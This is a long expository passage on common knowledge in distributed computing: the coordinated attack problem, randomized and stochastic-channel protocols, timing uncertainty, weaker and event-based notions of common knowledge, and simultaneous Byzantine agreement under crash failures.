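Facts can become common knowledge without messages. If both generals can see the same clock, at 5 o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is 5 o'clock. So if they had agreed, before going to their separate hilltops, to attack at dawn, they could do so. This is consistent with the theorem, because they would attack even if no messenger arrived. But they could not use messengers to call the attack off, since deleting the messages one at a time would lead back to a run in which they attack.

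The generals have common knowledge of their joint protocol, because the system contains only runs of that protocol. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, prove that agents need common knowledge of one another's strategies to solve the related consensus problem, where they must all settle on one value. The generals have this common knowledge and still cannot attack, so the difficulty does not come from ignorance of each other's protocol.

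The generals fail to attain common knowledge even when finitely many levels of mutual knowledge would be enough. Suppose the night is only long enough for three messages. The chain then ends at state 3 and has five states, so four levels of mutual knowledge amount to common knowledge. But after three messages the generals have only three levels. Fagin and colleagues point out that the infinite definition of common knowledge is therefore not the reason the generals fail, even though no night is long enough for infinitely many messengers.

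More generally, Fischer and Immerman showed that if each agent has only finitely many local states, common knowledge equals some finite level of mutual knowledge. The coordinated attack theorem still applies to such systems, so if a fact would not be common knowledge without messages, the agents cannot reach that level of mutual knowledge of it.

Guaranteed delivery does not help either if messages can take arbitrarily long. Halpern and Moses's proof uses only the second of their two conditions, which can still hold when every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on the delay. A messenger who is still on the way at dawn is as useless to the receiver as one who got lost. The next section discusses the complications that arise when delays have a known limit but an uncertain length.

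The generals could also stop requiring a simultaneous attack and require only that if one attacks, the other eventually does too. This is easy if every message eventually arrives, because A can send a message and attack, and B can attack when she gets it. Halpern and Moses prove that even this is impossible if messages can get lost.

Their proof uses a weaker, temporal version of common knowledge, but the main idea can be put more directly. Suppose a protocol guaranteed this. Among the runs with an attack, choose one in which as few messages as possible arrive before both generals have attacked. At least one must arrive, because otherwise neither general would attack. Now suppose the last of these messages is lost and nothing arrives afterwards. Its sender sees no difference and attacks as before, so by the guarantee the other general must eventually attack too. But fewer messages arrive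 in this run, which contradicts the choice of the original one. The argument fails when delivery is certain, because a run in which nothing more arrives is then impossible.

### Accepting a small risk

Halpern and Moses suspect that real generals would settle for less than a guarantee. They note that under suitable assumptions about how often messages arrive, a protocol can make it very likely that if one general attacks, so does the other. For example, suppose each messenger has an independent 50% chance of getting through. A sends ten messengers with the same message and then attacks in any case, and B attacks if at least one of them arrives. A then attacks alone with probability 1/1024. (The electronic mail game, discussed later, gives the players payoffs to weigh against such risks.)

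But an enemy who controls the valley could capture all ten messengers. Varghese and Lynch (1992), in *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols*, introduced a version of the problem in which an adversary decides which messages arrive, and the generals can toss coins. Each general has an input, 1 or 0, and sends a message in each of R rounds. The protocol must meet three requirements:

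- If either input is 0, neither general attacks.
- If both inputs are 1 and every message arrives, both attack.
- Whatever the adversary does, the probability that exactly one general attacks is at most ε.

Aspnes observes that the first requirement is natural for databases, where a transaction should not go ahead if any computer votes to cancel it.

Varghese and Lynch's protocol works for any number of agents. With two generals, it goes as follows:

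1. Before the first round, A picks a secret key at random from the numbers 1 to R and includes it in all his messages.
2. Each general keeps track of an information level, which starts at 0. Every message contains the sender's input and current level. A general who hears that the other has reached level m moves up to level m + 1, unless already at that level or higher.
3. After round R, a general attacks if he or she knows the key, knows that both inputs are 1, and has a level at least as high as the key.

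With more than two agents, each agent passes on everything it has heard. An agent's level is one more than the lowest level it has heard of among the others.

If every message arrives, both generals gain one level per round and finish at level R. No key is higher than R, so they both attack if both inputs are 1. If either input is 0, a general at level 1 or above knows this and does not attack. A general at level 0 never attacks, because the key is at least 1.

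The generals' levels never differ by more than 1, because a general can reach level m only after hearing that the other has reached level m − 1, and levels never go down. So if they finish at different levels, one is at m − 1 and the other at m, for some m. If the key is below m, both levels are high enough, and if it is above m, neither is. The generals disagree only if the key is exactly m, which has probability 1/R.

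Suppose R = 10 and both inputs are 1. The adversary might do any of the following.

| What arrives | Final levels, A and B | Both attack | Only one attacks | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 and 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything except B's message in round 10 | 9 and 10 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Everything except B's message in round 3 | 10 and 9 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Everything up to round 6, then nothing | 6 and 6 | 6/10 | 0 | 4/10 |
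| Everything up to round 6, then only A's message in round 7 | 6 and 7 | 6/10 | 1/10 | 3/10 |
| Only A's message in round 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/10 | 9/10 |
| Nothing | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The loss in round 3 leaves A at level 2 and B at level 3. In round 4, A learns that B is at level 3 and rises to level 4, while B learns only that A was at level 2 and stays at level 3. From then on they take turns gaining two levels, so they are still one level apart at the end. Losing any one of the 20 messages also leaves them one level apart, but the adversary can never raise the probability of disagreement above 1/10.

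To reduce the risk to one in a million, the generals would need a million rounds. They could halve the ten-round risk by picking the key from 1 to 20 instead, but then they would attack only half the time even if every message arrived. Safety (not attacking alone) therefore trades off against liveness (attacking when the messages arrive).

All this assumes that the adversary chooses the inputs and the losses without knowing the key. If he knew that the key was 7, he could let every message through for six rounds, then only A's message in round 7, and nothing after that. A would end at level 6 and B at level 7, so B would certainly attack alone. The adversary learns nothing about the key by watching messengers set out, because each general sends one in every round whatever the key is. But if he can read captured messages, the generals need to encrypt them.

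### Information levels and knowledge

Nancy Lynch wrote in a 1996 textbook that the protocol depends on what the processes know about each other's inputs, what they know about each other's knowledge of those inputs, and so on. Knight, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum made this precise in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (June 2026). Let p be a complete description of the actual inputs. They prove that, for n ≥ 1, agent i has information level n exactly when K_i E^(n−1) p holds but K_i E^n p does not.

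At level 1, a general knows both inputs. At level 2, she has heard that the other general reached level 1, so she knows that he knows the inputs. She also knows them herself, and knows that she does, so she knows that everyone knows them. Each further level adds one more "everyone knows that". Both generals have level n or higher exactly when E^n p holds, so if every message arrives, they finish with E^R p. (The paper at one point gives R − 1 as the corresponding level, which seems to be a slip.)

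A general therefore attacks when his or her knowledge that both inputs are 1 reaches at least the depth set by the key. Guaranteed coordination would require common knowledge, but the protocol requires only a finite depth of knowledge, chosen at random. If the depth were fixed in advance and the adversary knew it, the adversary could always arrange for one general to reach it and the other to fall just short.

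Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol can have a probability of disagreement below 1/(R + 1), which is slightly less than their protocol's 1/R. Knight, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised this bound to 1/R, so the protocol is optimal.

The proof follows the probability of attack along a path of runs. In any one run, the two generals' probabilities of attacking can differ by at most ε. For example, if A attacks with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.5, then A attacks alone with probability at least 0.2. A general who cannot distinguish two runs attacks with the same probability in both.

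Let both inputs be 1. The claim is that if every message arrives up to round i and none after that, each general attacks with probability at most iε. For i = 0, each general has heard nothing and cannot rule out that the other's input is 0. If it were 0, neither would be allowed to attack, so each general attacks with probability 0.

Suppose the claim is true for i, and let every message through round i + 1 arrive. If B's message in round i + 1 had been lost instead, A would have the same history as if everything had stopped after round i, so he would attack with probability at most iε, and B would attack with probability at most iε + ε. B cannot tell whether her message arrived, so the same limit applies to her when it does. The same argument works for A. When all R rounds succeed, both generals must attack with probability 1, so Rε is at least 1.

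The older proof, as Aspnes presents it, starts with a bound that is too loose by ε. It considers a general who has heard nothing and so cannot rule out that the other's input is 0. If that input is 0, the other general must not attack, so the proof concludes that this one attacks with probability at most ε. But the first requirement applies to both generals, so the probability must be 0. The difference is greatest when R = 1, where the old bound would allow a 1/2 risk of disagreement. If only A's message arrives in that single round, A has heard nothing and must not attack. B cannot tell this run from the one in which both messages arrive, so she must attack. They are therefore certain to disagree, as the new bound requires.

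Coin tosses let each general's probability of attacking rise gradually along the path. In a deterministic protocol, that probability is always 0 or 1, so at some step it has to jump from 0 to 1, and the generals disagree. In Varghese and Lynch's randomised protocol, the probability rises by 1/R with each successful round, the slowest steady rise that still reaches 1.

Knight, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also consider a setting in which at least one of the two processes' messages arrives in every round. With the inputs fixed, the states then form a line that triples in length each round. A longer line allows smaller steps, so the same kind of argument gives a lower bound on the risk of only c/3^R for some constant c. They do not say how close a protocol can get to this bound, but they note that Varghese and Lynch's protocol may no longer be the best.

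### Losses by chance

If messages are lost at random, the risk can fall much faster than 1/R. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2025) studies two processes that each send a message every round, with each message arriving independently with probability s. After r rounds, the smallest possible probability of disagreement is min(1 − s, s² + (1 − s)²)ʳ. If s = 0.9, this is one in ten billion after ten rounds.

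The processes achieve this without tossing coins. When s is at least 1/2, each process decides 1 if it knows of any input of 1, and otherwise decides 0. If the inputs differ, they disagree only when the message from the process with 1 gets lost, which has probability 1 − s. When s is at most 1/2, each process adopts the other's value if it receives it and otherwise keeps its own. If the inputs differ, they disagree when both messages arrive, because they swap values, or when neither arrives. Over several rounds, they repeat the rule, using each round's decisions as the next round's inputs.

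These figures are not directly comparable with Varghese and Lynch's, because the requirements differ. Here, two processes that start with the same value must decide on it no matter which messages are lost. Two generals who both wanted to attack would therefore do so even if no messages arrived, which Varghese and Lynch's first requirement rules out. The settings also differ in how messages are lost. An adversary can always choose a run in which the generals finish one level apart, however many rounds there are, whereas with random losses, runs that lead to disagreement become exponentially rare.

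In *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (2026), the same researchers extend the analysis to larger groups, where each message reaches either everyone or no one. For any given inputs, the states after one round form the cube from the muddy children puzzle. A process knows whether every other process's message got through, but not whether its own did, just as a child can see every forehead except her own. With three processes, the two rules above generalise naturally, and which one is best for a single round depends on whether s is above or below 2/3. Repeating the best one-round rule is optimal for two processes, but not for three or more.

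## Uncertain timing, and weaker or revised definitions

The generals could not rely on their messengers, who might get lost or take arbitrarily long. Suppose instead that every message arrives within one second, and that this is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses show that the agents may still never reach common knowledge of a new fact, because they are unsure exactly when each message arrives.

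In their example, a message from a processor R2 reaches a processor D2 either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. R2 sends one message, which does not mention the time. Let p be "R2 has sent the message". Suppose that ε is one second, and that R2 sends the message at noon and it takes the full second to arrive. Both processors may even have perfect clocks.

At one second past noon, D2 receives the message and knows p. R2 knows that D2 knows p, because the message has had time to arrive. But D2 cannot tell whether R2 sent the message at noon or just now. In the second case, R2 would have to wait until two seconds past noon to be sure that it had arrived. So D2 has to wait until then to know that R2 knows that D2 knows p.

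Write (0,1) for the state in which R2 sends the message 0 seconds after noon and it arrives 1 second after noon. At two seconds past noon, the following path leads to a state where p is false:

```
(0,1) ──D2── (1,1) ──R2── (1,2) ──D2── (2,2) ──R2── (2,3) ──D2── R2 has sent nothing
```

The chain resembles the one for Anne and Bill's consecutive numbers. R2 knows when it sent the message but not when the message arrived, and D2 knows when the message arrived but not when R2 sent it. In (2,3) the message is still on its way, so D2 cannot rule out that R2 has sent nothing.

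The path has five steps, so R2 and D2 have four levels of mutual knowledge of p. Each further second makes the path two steps longer, one for each processor. "R2 knows that D2 knows", repeated k times, therefore becomes true of p exactly k seconds after noon. After an hour, they have 7,200 levels of mutual knowledge but still no common knowledge.

A faster channel does not solve the problem. Fagin and colleagues point out that the argument also holds if ε is a nanosecond. R2 and D2 would then gain two billion levels of knowledge every second, but p would still never become common knowledge.

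### Removing the uncertainty

Uncertainty about the delay prevents p from becoming common knowledge. If the message always took exactly one second, p would become common knowledge at one second past noon, because D2 could work out when R2 sent the message and would no longer confuse (0,1) with (1,1).

A shared clock and a timestamp also work. Suppose the message begins, "This message is being sent at noon." Only (0,0) and (0,1) are then possible, and R2 cannot tell them apart. By one second past noon, D2 has the message in both cases, so p is common knowledge, even though R2 never learns which delay occurred. Even if the message arrives at noon, p does not become common knowledge until the full second has passed, because until then R2 does not know whether D2 has received it.

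Timestamps are not enough without a shared clock, even if the processors keep replying to each other. Suppose A's messages take one second to reach B and B's replies take two, so A can measure a round trip of three seconds. If A's messages took two seconds and B's took one, A might have the same history. B might too, except everything would happen one second later. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that no number of further messages can create new common knowledge in this setting.

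### A change that everyone must notice at once

C p holds exactly when any one member of the group knows "p and C p". If C p is false at one moment and true at the next, every member's history must have changed in between. Otherwise, a member whose history had stayed the same would already have known "p and C p" at the earlier moment, so C p would have been true then.

A message's arrival changes only one agent's history, while a tick of a shared clock changes every agent's history at once. R2 and D2 therefore reach common knowledge when the clock shows one second past noon, rather than when the message arrives.

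The usual model of a public announcement leaves this requirement implicit, because everyone in the model receives the announcement instantly. *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* (2025) separates sending from receiving. Its agents can be unsure which facts are true and which messages others have received so far.

### No new common knowledge

Halpern and Moses extend the result from R2 and D2 to any system with "temporal imprecision", where any processor could be running slightly late without this being detectable. More precisely, given any run r, time t and processor i, there must be, for every sufficiently small delay, another run r′ in which i has the same history as in r but later by that delay, while every other processor has the same history as in r at the same times, up to time t.

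In a system with temporal imprecision, a group of two or more agents has common knowledge of a fact at time t in a run if and only if it had common knowledge of that fact at time 0.

To prove this, we look for a path back to time 0. Suppose i could be running a millisecond late, and let j be another member of the group. Two steps lead from time t to a moment one millisecond earlier in the same run:

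```
r at time t ──j── r′ at time t ──i── r one millisecond before t
```

Repeating these two steps reaches earlier and earlier moments. The permitted delay may differ at each stage, so the full proof must also show that the steps eventually reach time 0. All the moments of a run therefore belong to one component, so the same facts are common knowledge at each of them. Going back an hour in steps of this size takes 7.2 million links, but reachability allows any finite number.

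Real systems seem to meet the condition. Halpern and Moses show that it is enough for each processor's start time to be slightly uncertain and for message delivery times to vary between known limits. We construct r′ by starting processor i slightly later, with messages to it taking slightly longer and messages from it taking correspondingly less time. The same events then occur at each processor in the same order and at the same readings on its own clock.

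### Handshakes and meetings

Agreement and coordinated action seem to require common knowledge, which imprecise timing makes impossible. Paradoxically, people still make agreements and computer networks still coordinate their work. Even the muddy children do not hear and understand their father at exactly the same moment, so strictly speaking, his statement never becomes common knowledge.

Gonczarowski and Moses apply the same argument to an online video meeting. Because internet delays fluctuate, none of the new ideas people raise are common knowledge at the end of the meeting. A handshake doesn't make a deal common knowledge either, because the two people's brains take slightly different and uncertain times to register the handshake. A handshake is a perfectly coordinated event only in a model that ignores these differences.

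Most tasks do not require exact simultaneity. The children in the muddy children puzzle need only as many levels of mutual knowledge as there are muddy foreheads, and people who shake hands on a deal usually do not care about a difference of a few milliseconds.

### Three weaker kinds of common knowledge

Halpern and Moses define a state of knowledge for each of several weaker kinds of coordination. They start from the equation X = E(p and X), replace E ("everyone knows") with a weaker condition, and again take the greatest solution.

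| State of knowledge | Condition that replaces "everyone knows p" | Coordination it supports |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | Each member knows p at some moment within an interval of ε seconds that includes the present | All act within ε seconds of each other |
| Eventual common knowledge | Each member knows p at some time during the run | If one acts, all act at some time |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Each member knows p when that member's own clock reads T | Each acts when its own clock reads T |

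R2 and D2 have ε-common knowledge of p as soon as R2 sends the message. Within one second they will both know p, and each will know that they will both know it within such an interval, and so on. Two generals with an equally reliable messenger could therefore attack within ε seconds of each other if General A attacks immediately after sending the order and General B attacks when she receives it.

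If messages are certain to arrive but may take any amount of time, a message can produce eventual common knowledge, though not ε-common knowledge. Eventual common knowledge is enough for the generals' looser plan, in which one may attack long after the other.

Timestamped common knowledge does not require the clocks to agree. Suppose R2's and D2's clocks differ by at most two seconds, and messages take at most one second to arrive. R2 sends a message when its clock reads noon, and the message includes this time and both limits. The message must arrive by the time D2's clock reads three seconds past noon. By the time R2's clock reads three seconds past noon, R2 knows that D2 will have the message when D2's clock reads that time. So the message is timestamped common knowledge for three seconds past noon, although the two clocks may reach that time up to two seconds apart.

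The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on the clocks. If they always agree, timestamped common knowledge at time T is the same as ordinary common knowledge at that time. If they are always within ε seconds of each other, it implies ε-common knowledge. If the only guarantee is that each clock reads T at some time, it implies eventual common knowledge.

These weaker states do not behave like knowledge in every respect. Just before noon, two people with accurate clocks each know that it is before noon, and half a second later each knows that it is not. So within a one-second interval, "everyone knows" both a statement and its negation. This could not happen if the people never forgot anything and both statements stayed true once they became true, as "R2 has sent the message" does. Everyone would then know both at once by the end of the interval, which is impossible for a statement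 and its negation.

For eventual common knowledge, the infinite list is weaker than the greatest solution. Suppose messengers may get lost, but one night they all arrive and the generals go on acknowledging messages forever. Let p be "General A wants to attack". The generals will reach each finite level of mutual knowledge of p at some time, so every statement of the form "everyone will at some time know that everyone will at some time know ... p" is true from the start. But p never becomes eventual common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can get lost, sending them cannot make a fact eventual or ε-common knowledge unless it would have become so at some time without messages.

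Successful messages can, however, prevent ε-common knowledge. Suppose R2 and D2 have synchronised clocks but an unreliable link. Each sends "OK" at time 0. At each later second k, a processor sends another "OK" only if it has received k "OK"s so far. If an "OK" fails to arrive within a second, the processor waiting for it knows this and stops sending. The other processor notices the silence within another second. The failure then becomes ε-common knowledge, with ε equal to one second. If every message arrives within a second, there is no failure to know about.

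### Committing a transaction

Databases use weaker coordination of this kind. When several sites commit a transaction, they in effect agree that it has taken place, but usually at slightly different times. Halpern and Moses call the interval between the first commitment and the last a "window of vulnerability", during which the sites may have inconsistent histories.

For example, suppose a bank moves $100 from an account at one site to an account at another. The first site subtracts the money a moment before the second adds it. Anyone who adds up the two balances during that moment will find $100 missing. Once both sites have committed the transaction, their records agree again.

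If the sites commit within a known time ε of each other, the transaction is ε-common knowledge from the first commitment onwards. That is enough unless somebody needs to compare balances before all the sites have committed, in which case the bank can use timestamps instead. Halpern and Moses note that a protocol's phase number can serve as a clock reading. The bank could then query each site for its balance at the end of phase 5, even if the sites finish that phase at different times.

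### When it is safe to pretend

Programmers often act as if facts were common knowledge without using any of these definitions. Suppose R2 treats p as common knowledge as soon as it sends the message, and D2 does so as soon as the message arrives. R2 may then be wrong for up to a second. Halpern and Moses argue that such an assumption can be safe if no processor ever observes anything that contradicts it, a condition they call internal knowledge consistency.

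Let R be the set of all possible runs and R′ a smaller set in which everything the processors take themselves to know is true. The assumption is internally consistent if, at every point in R, each processor has the same history as it has at some point in R′, which may be a different point for each processor.

For R2 and D2, R′ can contain just the runs in which the message arrives immediately. If R2 sends the message at noon, its history is the same whether or not the message is delayed. If the message arrives a second later, D2's history matches a run in which R2 sent it a second after noon. As long as they exchange nothing else, neither can discover that they are wrong to believe the message arrived immediately.

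The bank has no such protection if a customer can read both balances during the window. The customer's observations would never occur in a run where both sites commit together. The second site could prevent this by delaying its answer until it had committed too.

But an error can matter even when the agents cannot detect it. If R2 and D2 must press two buttons at exactly the same time, they will fail even if they never find out. Fagin and colleagues therefore compare a simple model with a more detailed one by checking whether the agents meet the same specification in both.

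In the detailed model of the muddy children, each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process what the father or another child says. The father waits for all the answers before asking his next question, and no child hears another's answer before giving her own. The children still answer "yes" when they know they are muddy and "no" otherwise, as in the simple model, where everyone hears everything at once. If the specification also required them to answer simultaneously, the simple model would no longer be adequate. This test seems the better guide for designers, because it directly checks whether the system does its job.

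### Knowledge at each agent's own event

Gonczarowski and Moses object that it is unclear how far one can extend such "as if" reasoning, and change the definition of common knowledge instead. Their earlier paper, *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013), describes a step in this direction. When agents must act at exact time differences from each other, the relevant form of common knowledge concerns what each agent knows at a different time, fixed in advance. The new definition uses events instead of these fixed times.

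We choose one local event for each member, such as sending a message or receiving it. An event is local to a member if that member always knows when it is happening. Let e be the list of chosen events. Then:

- K_i@e p means that i's event happens at some time in the run, and whenever it does, i knows p.
- E@e p means that K_i@e p holds for every member i.
- C@e p means that E@e p, E@e E@e p, E@e E@e E@e p and so on are all true.

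C@e p is also the greatest solution of X = E@e(p and X). It is a property of a whole run, so it does not begin at any particular moment.

Gonczarowski and Moses illustrate the definition with two generals who want to attack together at sundown. Around noon, General A learns whether conditions will be favourable. If so, he sends an emissary to tell General B. The emissary is certain to arrive, but the journey can take between one and two hours. Each general must start preparing at least an hour before sundown. Neither has an accurate clock, and they can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown.

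Under the traditional definition, the news does not become common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But suppose A's event is sending the emissary with good news, and B's is receiving him. When A sends the emissary, A knows that conditions will be favourable. A also knows that when the emissary arrives, B will know this too, and will know that A knew it when sending him, and so on. So A can start preparing when the emissary leaves, and B can start when the emissary arrives.

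The induction rule confirms this without a list of levels. Let q be "A sends the emissary with good news at some time in this run". If q is true, both events happen, A knows q at his event, and B knows q at hers. So q implies E@e q, and therefore C@e q. Since A sends this message only if conditions will be favourable, it is also common knowledge in the new sense that they will be.

### Paths between runs

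The new definition has a reachability test as well, but its graph joins whole runs instead of points. Two runs have a link if some member's event happens in both and that member has the same history when it happens. C@e p holds in a run if:

- at least one member's event happens in that run;
- in every run reachable from it, either all the members' events happen or none do;
- p is true whenever any of these events happens in any reachable run.

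Gonczarowski and Moses call the second condition co-occurrence. Unlike Clark and Marshall's copresence, it does not require the members to meet, and the events can be any length of time apart.

For R2 and D2, let the events be sending and receiving the message. The long chain remains, because R2 is still unsure when the message arrived and D2 is still unsure when R2 sent it. But the old path ended at a moment when D2 was still waiting and could not rule out that R2 had sent nothing. The new test applies to D2 only when the message arrives, when D2 knows that R2 has sent it. So every reachable run passes the test, and p is common knowledge in the new sense.

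If the emissary might get lost, co-occurrence fails. When A sends him, A cannot tell whether he will arrive, and if he does not, B's event never happens. So C@e p fails even in the runs where he arrives. Gonczarowski and Moses do not regard this as a weakness of their definition, since consequences of common knowledge also fail when messages can get lost.

### What survives the change

The new definition agrees with the old one in settings where knowledge does not change over time. It still has an induction rule, and when a member's event happens, that member knows that the fact is common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses also prove a version of Aumann's agreement theorem for cases where each agent's event happens at most once in a run and the agents assign probabilities to a fact that does not change during the run. The theorem does not cover "It is raining today", because someone who sends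 a message on a wet Monday and someone who receives it on a sunny Tuesday can rightly disagree about it.

The definition also describes the best strategies in a family of games about a joint attack. In one, A must start attacking by period 49 and B by period 99, but A's messages take 50 or 51 periods to arrive. A therefore has to commit before B can have heard anything. They can still succeed whenever conditions are favourable, because A knows that his message will arrive before B's deadline.

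More generally, suppose a failed attack has a payoff of minus infinity. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that the players do best if they share everything they observe and each attacks as soon as it is common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are favourable and that both players' events happen before their deadlines. The result covers games in which the players need one message, two messages in sequence, or two independent messages.

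The definition gives up simultaneity. The generals can prepare at different times, but to attack together they still need to see the sun go down. Whether a fact is common knowledge also depends on which events we choose, and the definition does not cover what the agents know at other times.

Gonczarowski and Moses present their definition as a resolution of the paradox. It explains how people can coordinate by messages without acting at the same instant. But the theorem about imprecise timing still holds for common knowledge as originally defined, so any task that requires simultaneous action is as difficult as before.

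The new notion is close to eventual common knowledge and implies it, because if each member knows "p and C@e p" at some event in the run, then each member knows it at some time. The new notion has the advantage of also identifying when each member has the knowledge and can act on it. For this reason, its infinite list and its greatest solution agree, whereas those for eventual common knowledge do not.

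### Belief at the time of acting

Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, independently reached a related idea by asking what people have to believe to act jointly. In their example, General Y finds an enemy camp that she is too weak to attack. She knows that General Z will arrive at noon the next day, but he has not heard about the enemy. Following her training, she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat, leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them, and moves on. At 11:30 the next morning, she receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z. Z arrives at noon and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping.

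The two generals surely defeated the enemy together, but they never had common belief in their plan. Before noon, Z did not know there was an enemy, and from 11:30 onwards Y thought Z would never come. Their success depended on Y believing in the plan when she set the traps and Z believing in it when he attacked.

A fact is action-stamped common belief if every member believes it whenever that member acts towards the group's plan, believes at those times that every member believes it whenever acting, and so on. A member can act several times, as Y would if she set traps south of a town and later set others to the west.

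Friedenberg and Halpern prove that a fact is action-stamped common belief at every point of a system exactly when, at every point, each member who is acting believes it. So, as with the induction rule, one level of belief is enough if it holds throughout the system. They apply this to the belief that everyone will do their part. Two crooks who each disable half of a bank's security systems without knowing about each other do not have this belief, so they are not robbing the bank jointly.

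The difference could matter for a machine that must decide whether to cooperate. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine rescuers who enter a collapsed building and strengthen its roof so that a robot can safely remove it. They expect the robot within two or three hours, but it arrives after almost eight. By then the robot cannot rule out that they have stopped expecting it. If its designers made it wait for ordinary common belief, it would refuse to start, and everyone inside would have to wait a week for heavier machinery. With action-stamped common belief, it needs to consider only what the rescuers believed while they strengthened the roof.

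Gonczarowski and Moses require every member's event to happen, but Friedenberg and Halpern count a member's belief only if and when that member acts. Suppose general A prepares as soon as he sends the emissary, general B prepares only if the emissary arrives, and the emissary may get lost. Each general knows, when preparing, that conditions are favourable. So they have action-stamped common belief that conditions are favourable, even in a run where A prepares alone, but they do not have common knowledge of it in Gonczarowski and Moses's sense.

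That does not mean the generals can rely on each other. They would need to believe that both will prepare, and A cannot be sure of this when he sends the emissary. So action-stamped common belief supports joint action only if the belief is that everyone will do their part, whereas Gonczarowski and Moses's definition includes the guarantee that every event happens. Friedenberg and Halpern's weaker condition also depends on the members being free to act at different times. If they have to act simultaneously, they still need ordinary common belief.

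## Deciding at the same moment when processes crash

Some machines have to act simultaneously. Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, gives the examples of releasing stock market information fairly and coordinating the actuators that control an aeroplane. If the machines share a clock and every message arrives on time, they avoid the problems of lost messengers and uncertain delays, but some of the machines may still fail.

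The standard version of this problem is simultaneous Byzantine agreement. There are n processes, which work in rounds. In each round, every process sends messages to all the others and receives theirs before the next round starts. At most t processes crash. A process that crashes in some round may send all, some or none of that round's messages, and it sends nothing afterwards. Each process starts with an initial value, 0 or 1. A protocol has four requirements:

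- Every process that does not crash decides 0 or 1 and never changes its decision.
- These processes all decide the same value.
- They all decide in the same round.
- If all n initial values are the same, they decide that value.

One simple protocol is FloodSet, from Lynch's 1996 textbook. In each round, every process sends the others the set of initial values it has collected so far. After round t + 1, it decides the smallest value in its set. At most t processes crash, so at least one of the first t + 1 rounds is clean, meaning that no process crashes in it. In a clean round, all the surviving processes receive the same messages and end up with the same set. No new value can appear after that, so they all decide the same value.

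This argument works in every run, so after round t + 1 it is common knowledge that there has been a clean round. The two generals could not argue like this because they had no limit on how many messengers might get lost. (With slightly imprecise clocks, the processes would decide in the same numbered round but not at exactly the same instant.)

Every protocol needs t + 1 rounds in the worst case, but *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment* (Dwork and Moses, 1986) presents one that sometimes needs only two. Researchers had often taken the worst-case bound to mean that no protocol could ever finish in fewer than t + 1 rounds.

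### What a decision requires

Suppose the surviving processes all decide 0 after some round. As with the generals' attack, acting simultaneously requires common knowledge among them that they are doing so. They would not decide 0 if every process had started with 1, so it is also common knowledge that some process started with 0. Likewise, deciding 1 requires common knowledge that some process started with 1.

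This common knowledge is also sufficient, because the survivors all gain it in the same round and can act on it together. Dwork and Moses's protocol therefore has each process do the following after every round:

1. If it is common knowledge among the survivors that some process started with 0, decide 0.
2. Otherwise, if it is common knowledge among them that some process started with 1, decide 1.
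3. Otherwise, send everything you have observed to all the other processes in the next round.

Computer scientists call this a knowledge-based program, because its tests refer to what processes know rather than the values of variables. To run it, a programmer still has to work out which observations pass each test.

Moses's thesis, *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1986), which includes the joint work with Dwork, proves that this protocol is optimal in all runs. No correct protocol decides in an earlier round, whatever the initial values and pattern of crashes. The proof relies on the processes sending everything they have observed, so if a process cannot distinguish two combinations of initial values and crashes under this protocol, it cannot distinguish them under any other.

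### A group whose members may crash

The tests refer to common knowledge among the survivors, the processes that have not crashed so far. If the group included crashed processes, no decision would ever be possible. In Moses's model, a crashed process has the same information whatever happened before it crashed, so it cannot rule out that all the initial values were 0, or that they were all 1. Even if no process has crashed, a survivor cannot rule out that another process crashed a moment ago, just after sending its messages. At most two steps would then lead from any state to one in which all the initial values were 1, and at most two to one in which they were all 0. So it could never be common knowledge that some process started with 0, or that some process started with 1.

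The survivors may not know exactly who the other survivors are, and the definitions can allow for this. At each state, E p means that every survivor in that state knows p. A link between two states counts only if it belongs to a process that is a survivor in both. A survivor knows that it has not crashed, and common knowledge among the survivors keeps all the S5 properties.

Distributed knowledge loses one of these properties, negative introspection. Suppose process A crashes in round 1 after sending its initial value only to B, and B crashes in the same round after sending all its own messages. The survivors cannot work out A's initial value, even by pooling their information. But for all they know, B is still running, in which case the pool would include A's value. So they lack distributed knowledge of A's value without having distributed knowledge that they lack it.

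Some authors require agreement only among processes that never crash, and others among all those that have not crashed yet. Van der Meyden proves that the two versions are equivalent for crash failures, as long as at least one process never crashes. For any two processes that are still running, there is a possible run that has looked the same to both so far and in which neither ever crashes. The protocol must make them decide together in that run, so it makes them decide together in the actual run too.

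### How early crashes bring the decision forward

The round in which the survivors decide depends on when crashes become visible. Let F(k) be the number of crashes that are distributed knowledge among the survivors after round k. The waste W of a run is the largest value of F(k) − k over all k ≥ 0. Since F(0) = 0, W is never negative.

If at least two processes are certain to survive, Dwork and Moses's protocol decides after exactly t + 1 − W rounds. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) also covers the case where only one process is certain to survive, by replacing t + 1 with n − 1 whenever n − 1 is smaller.

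The table shows what happens with six processes, of which at most three crash.

| Crashes | F(1), F(2), F(3) | Waste | Decision after round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One visible crash in each of rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Two visible crashes in round 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Three in round 1, each after sending all its messages | 0, 3, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Three visible crashes in round 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 |

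With no crashes, the formula gives 3 + 1 − 0 = 4. With three visible crashes in round 1, F(1) − 1 = 2, so it gives 3 + 1 − 2 = 2.

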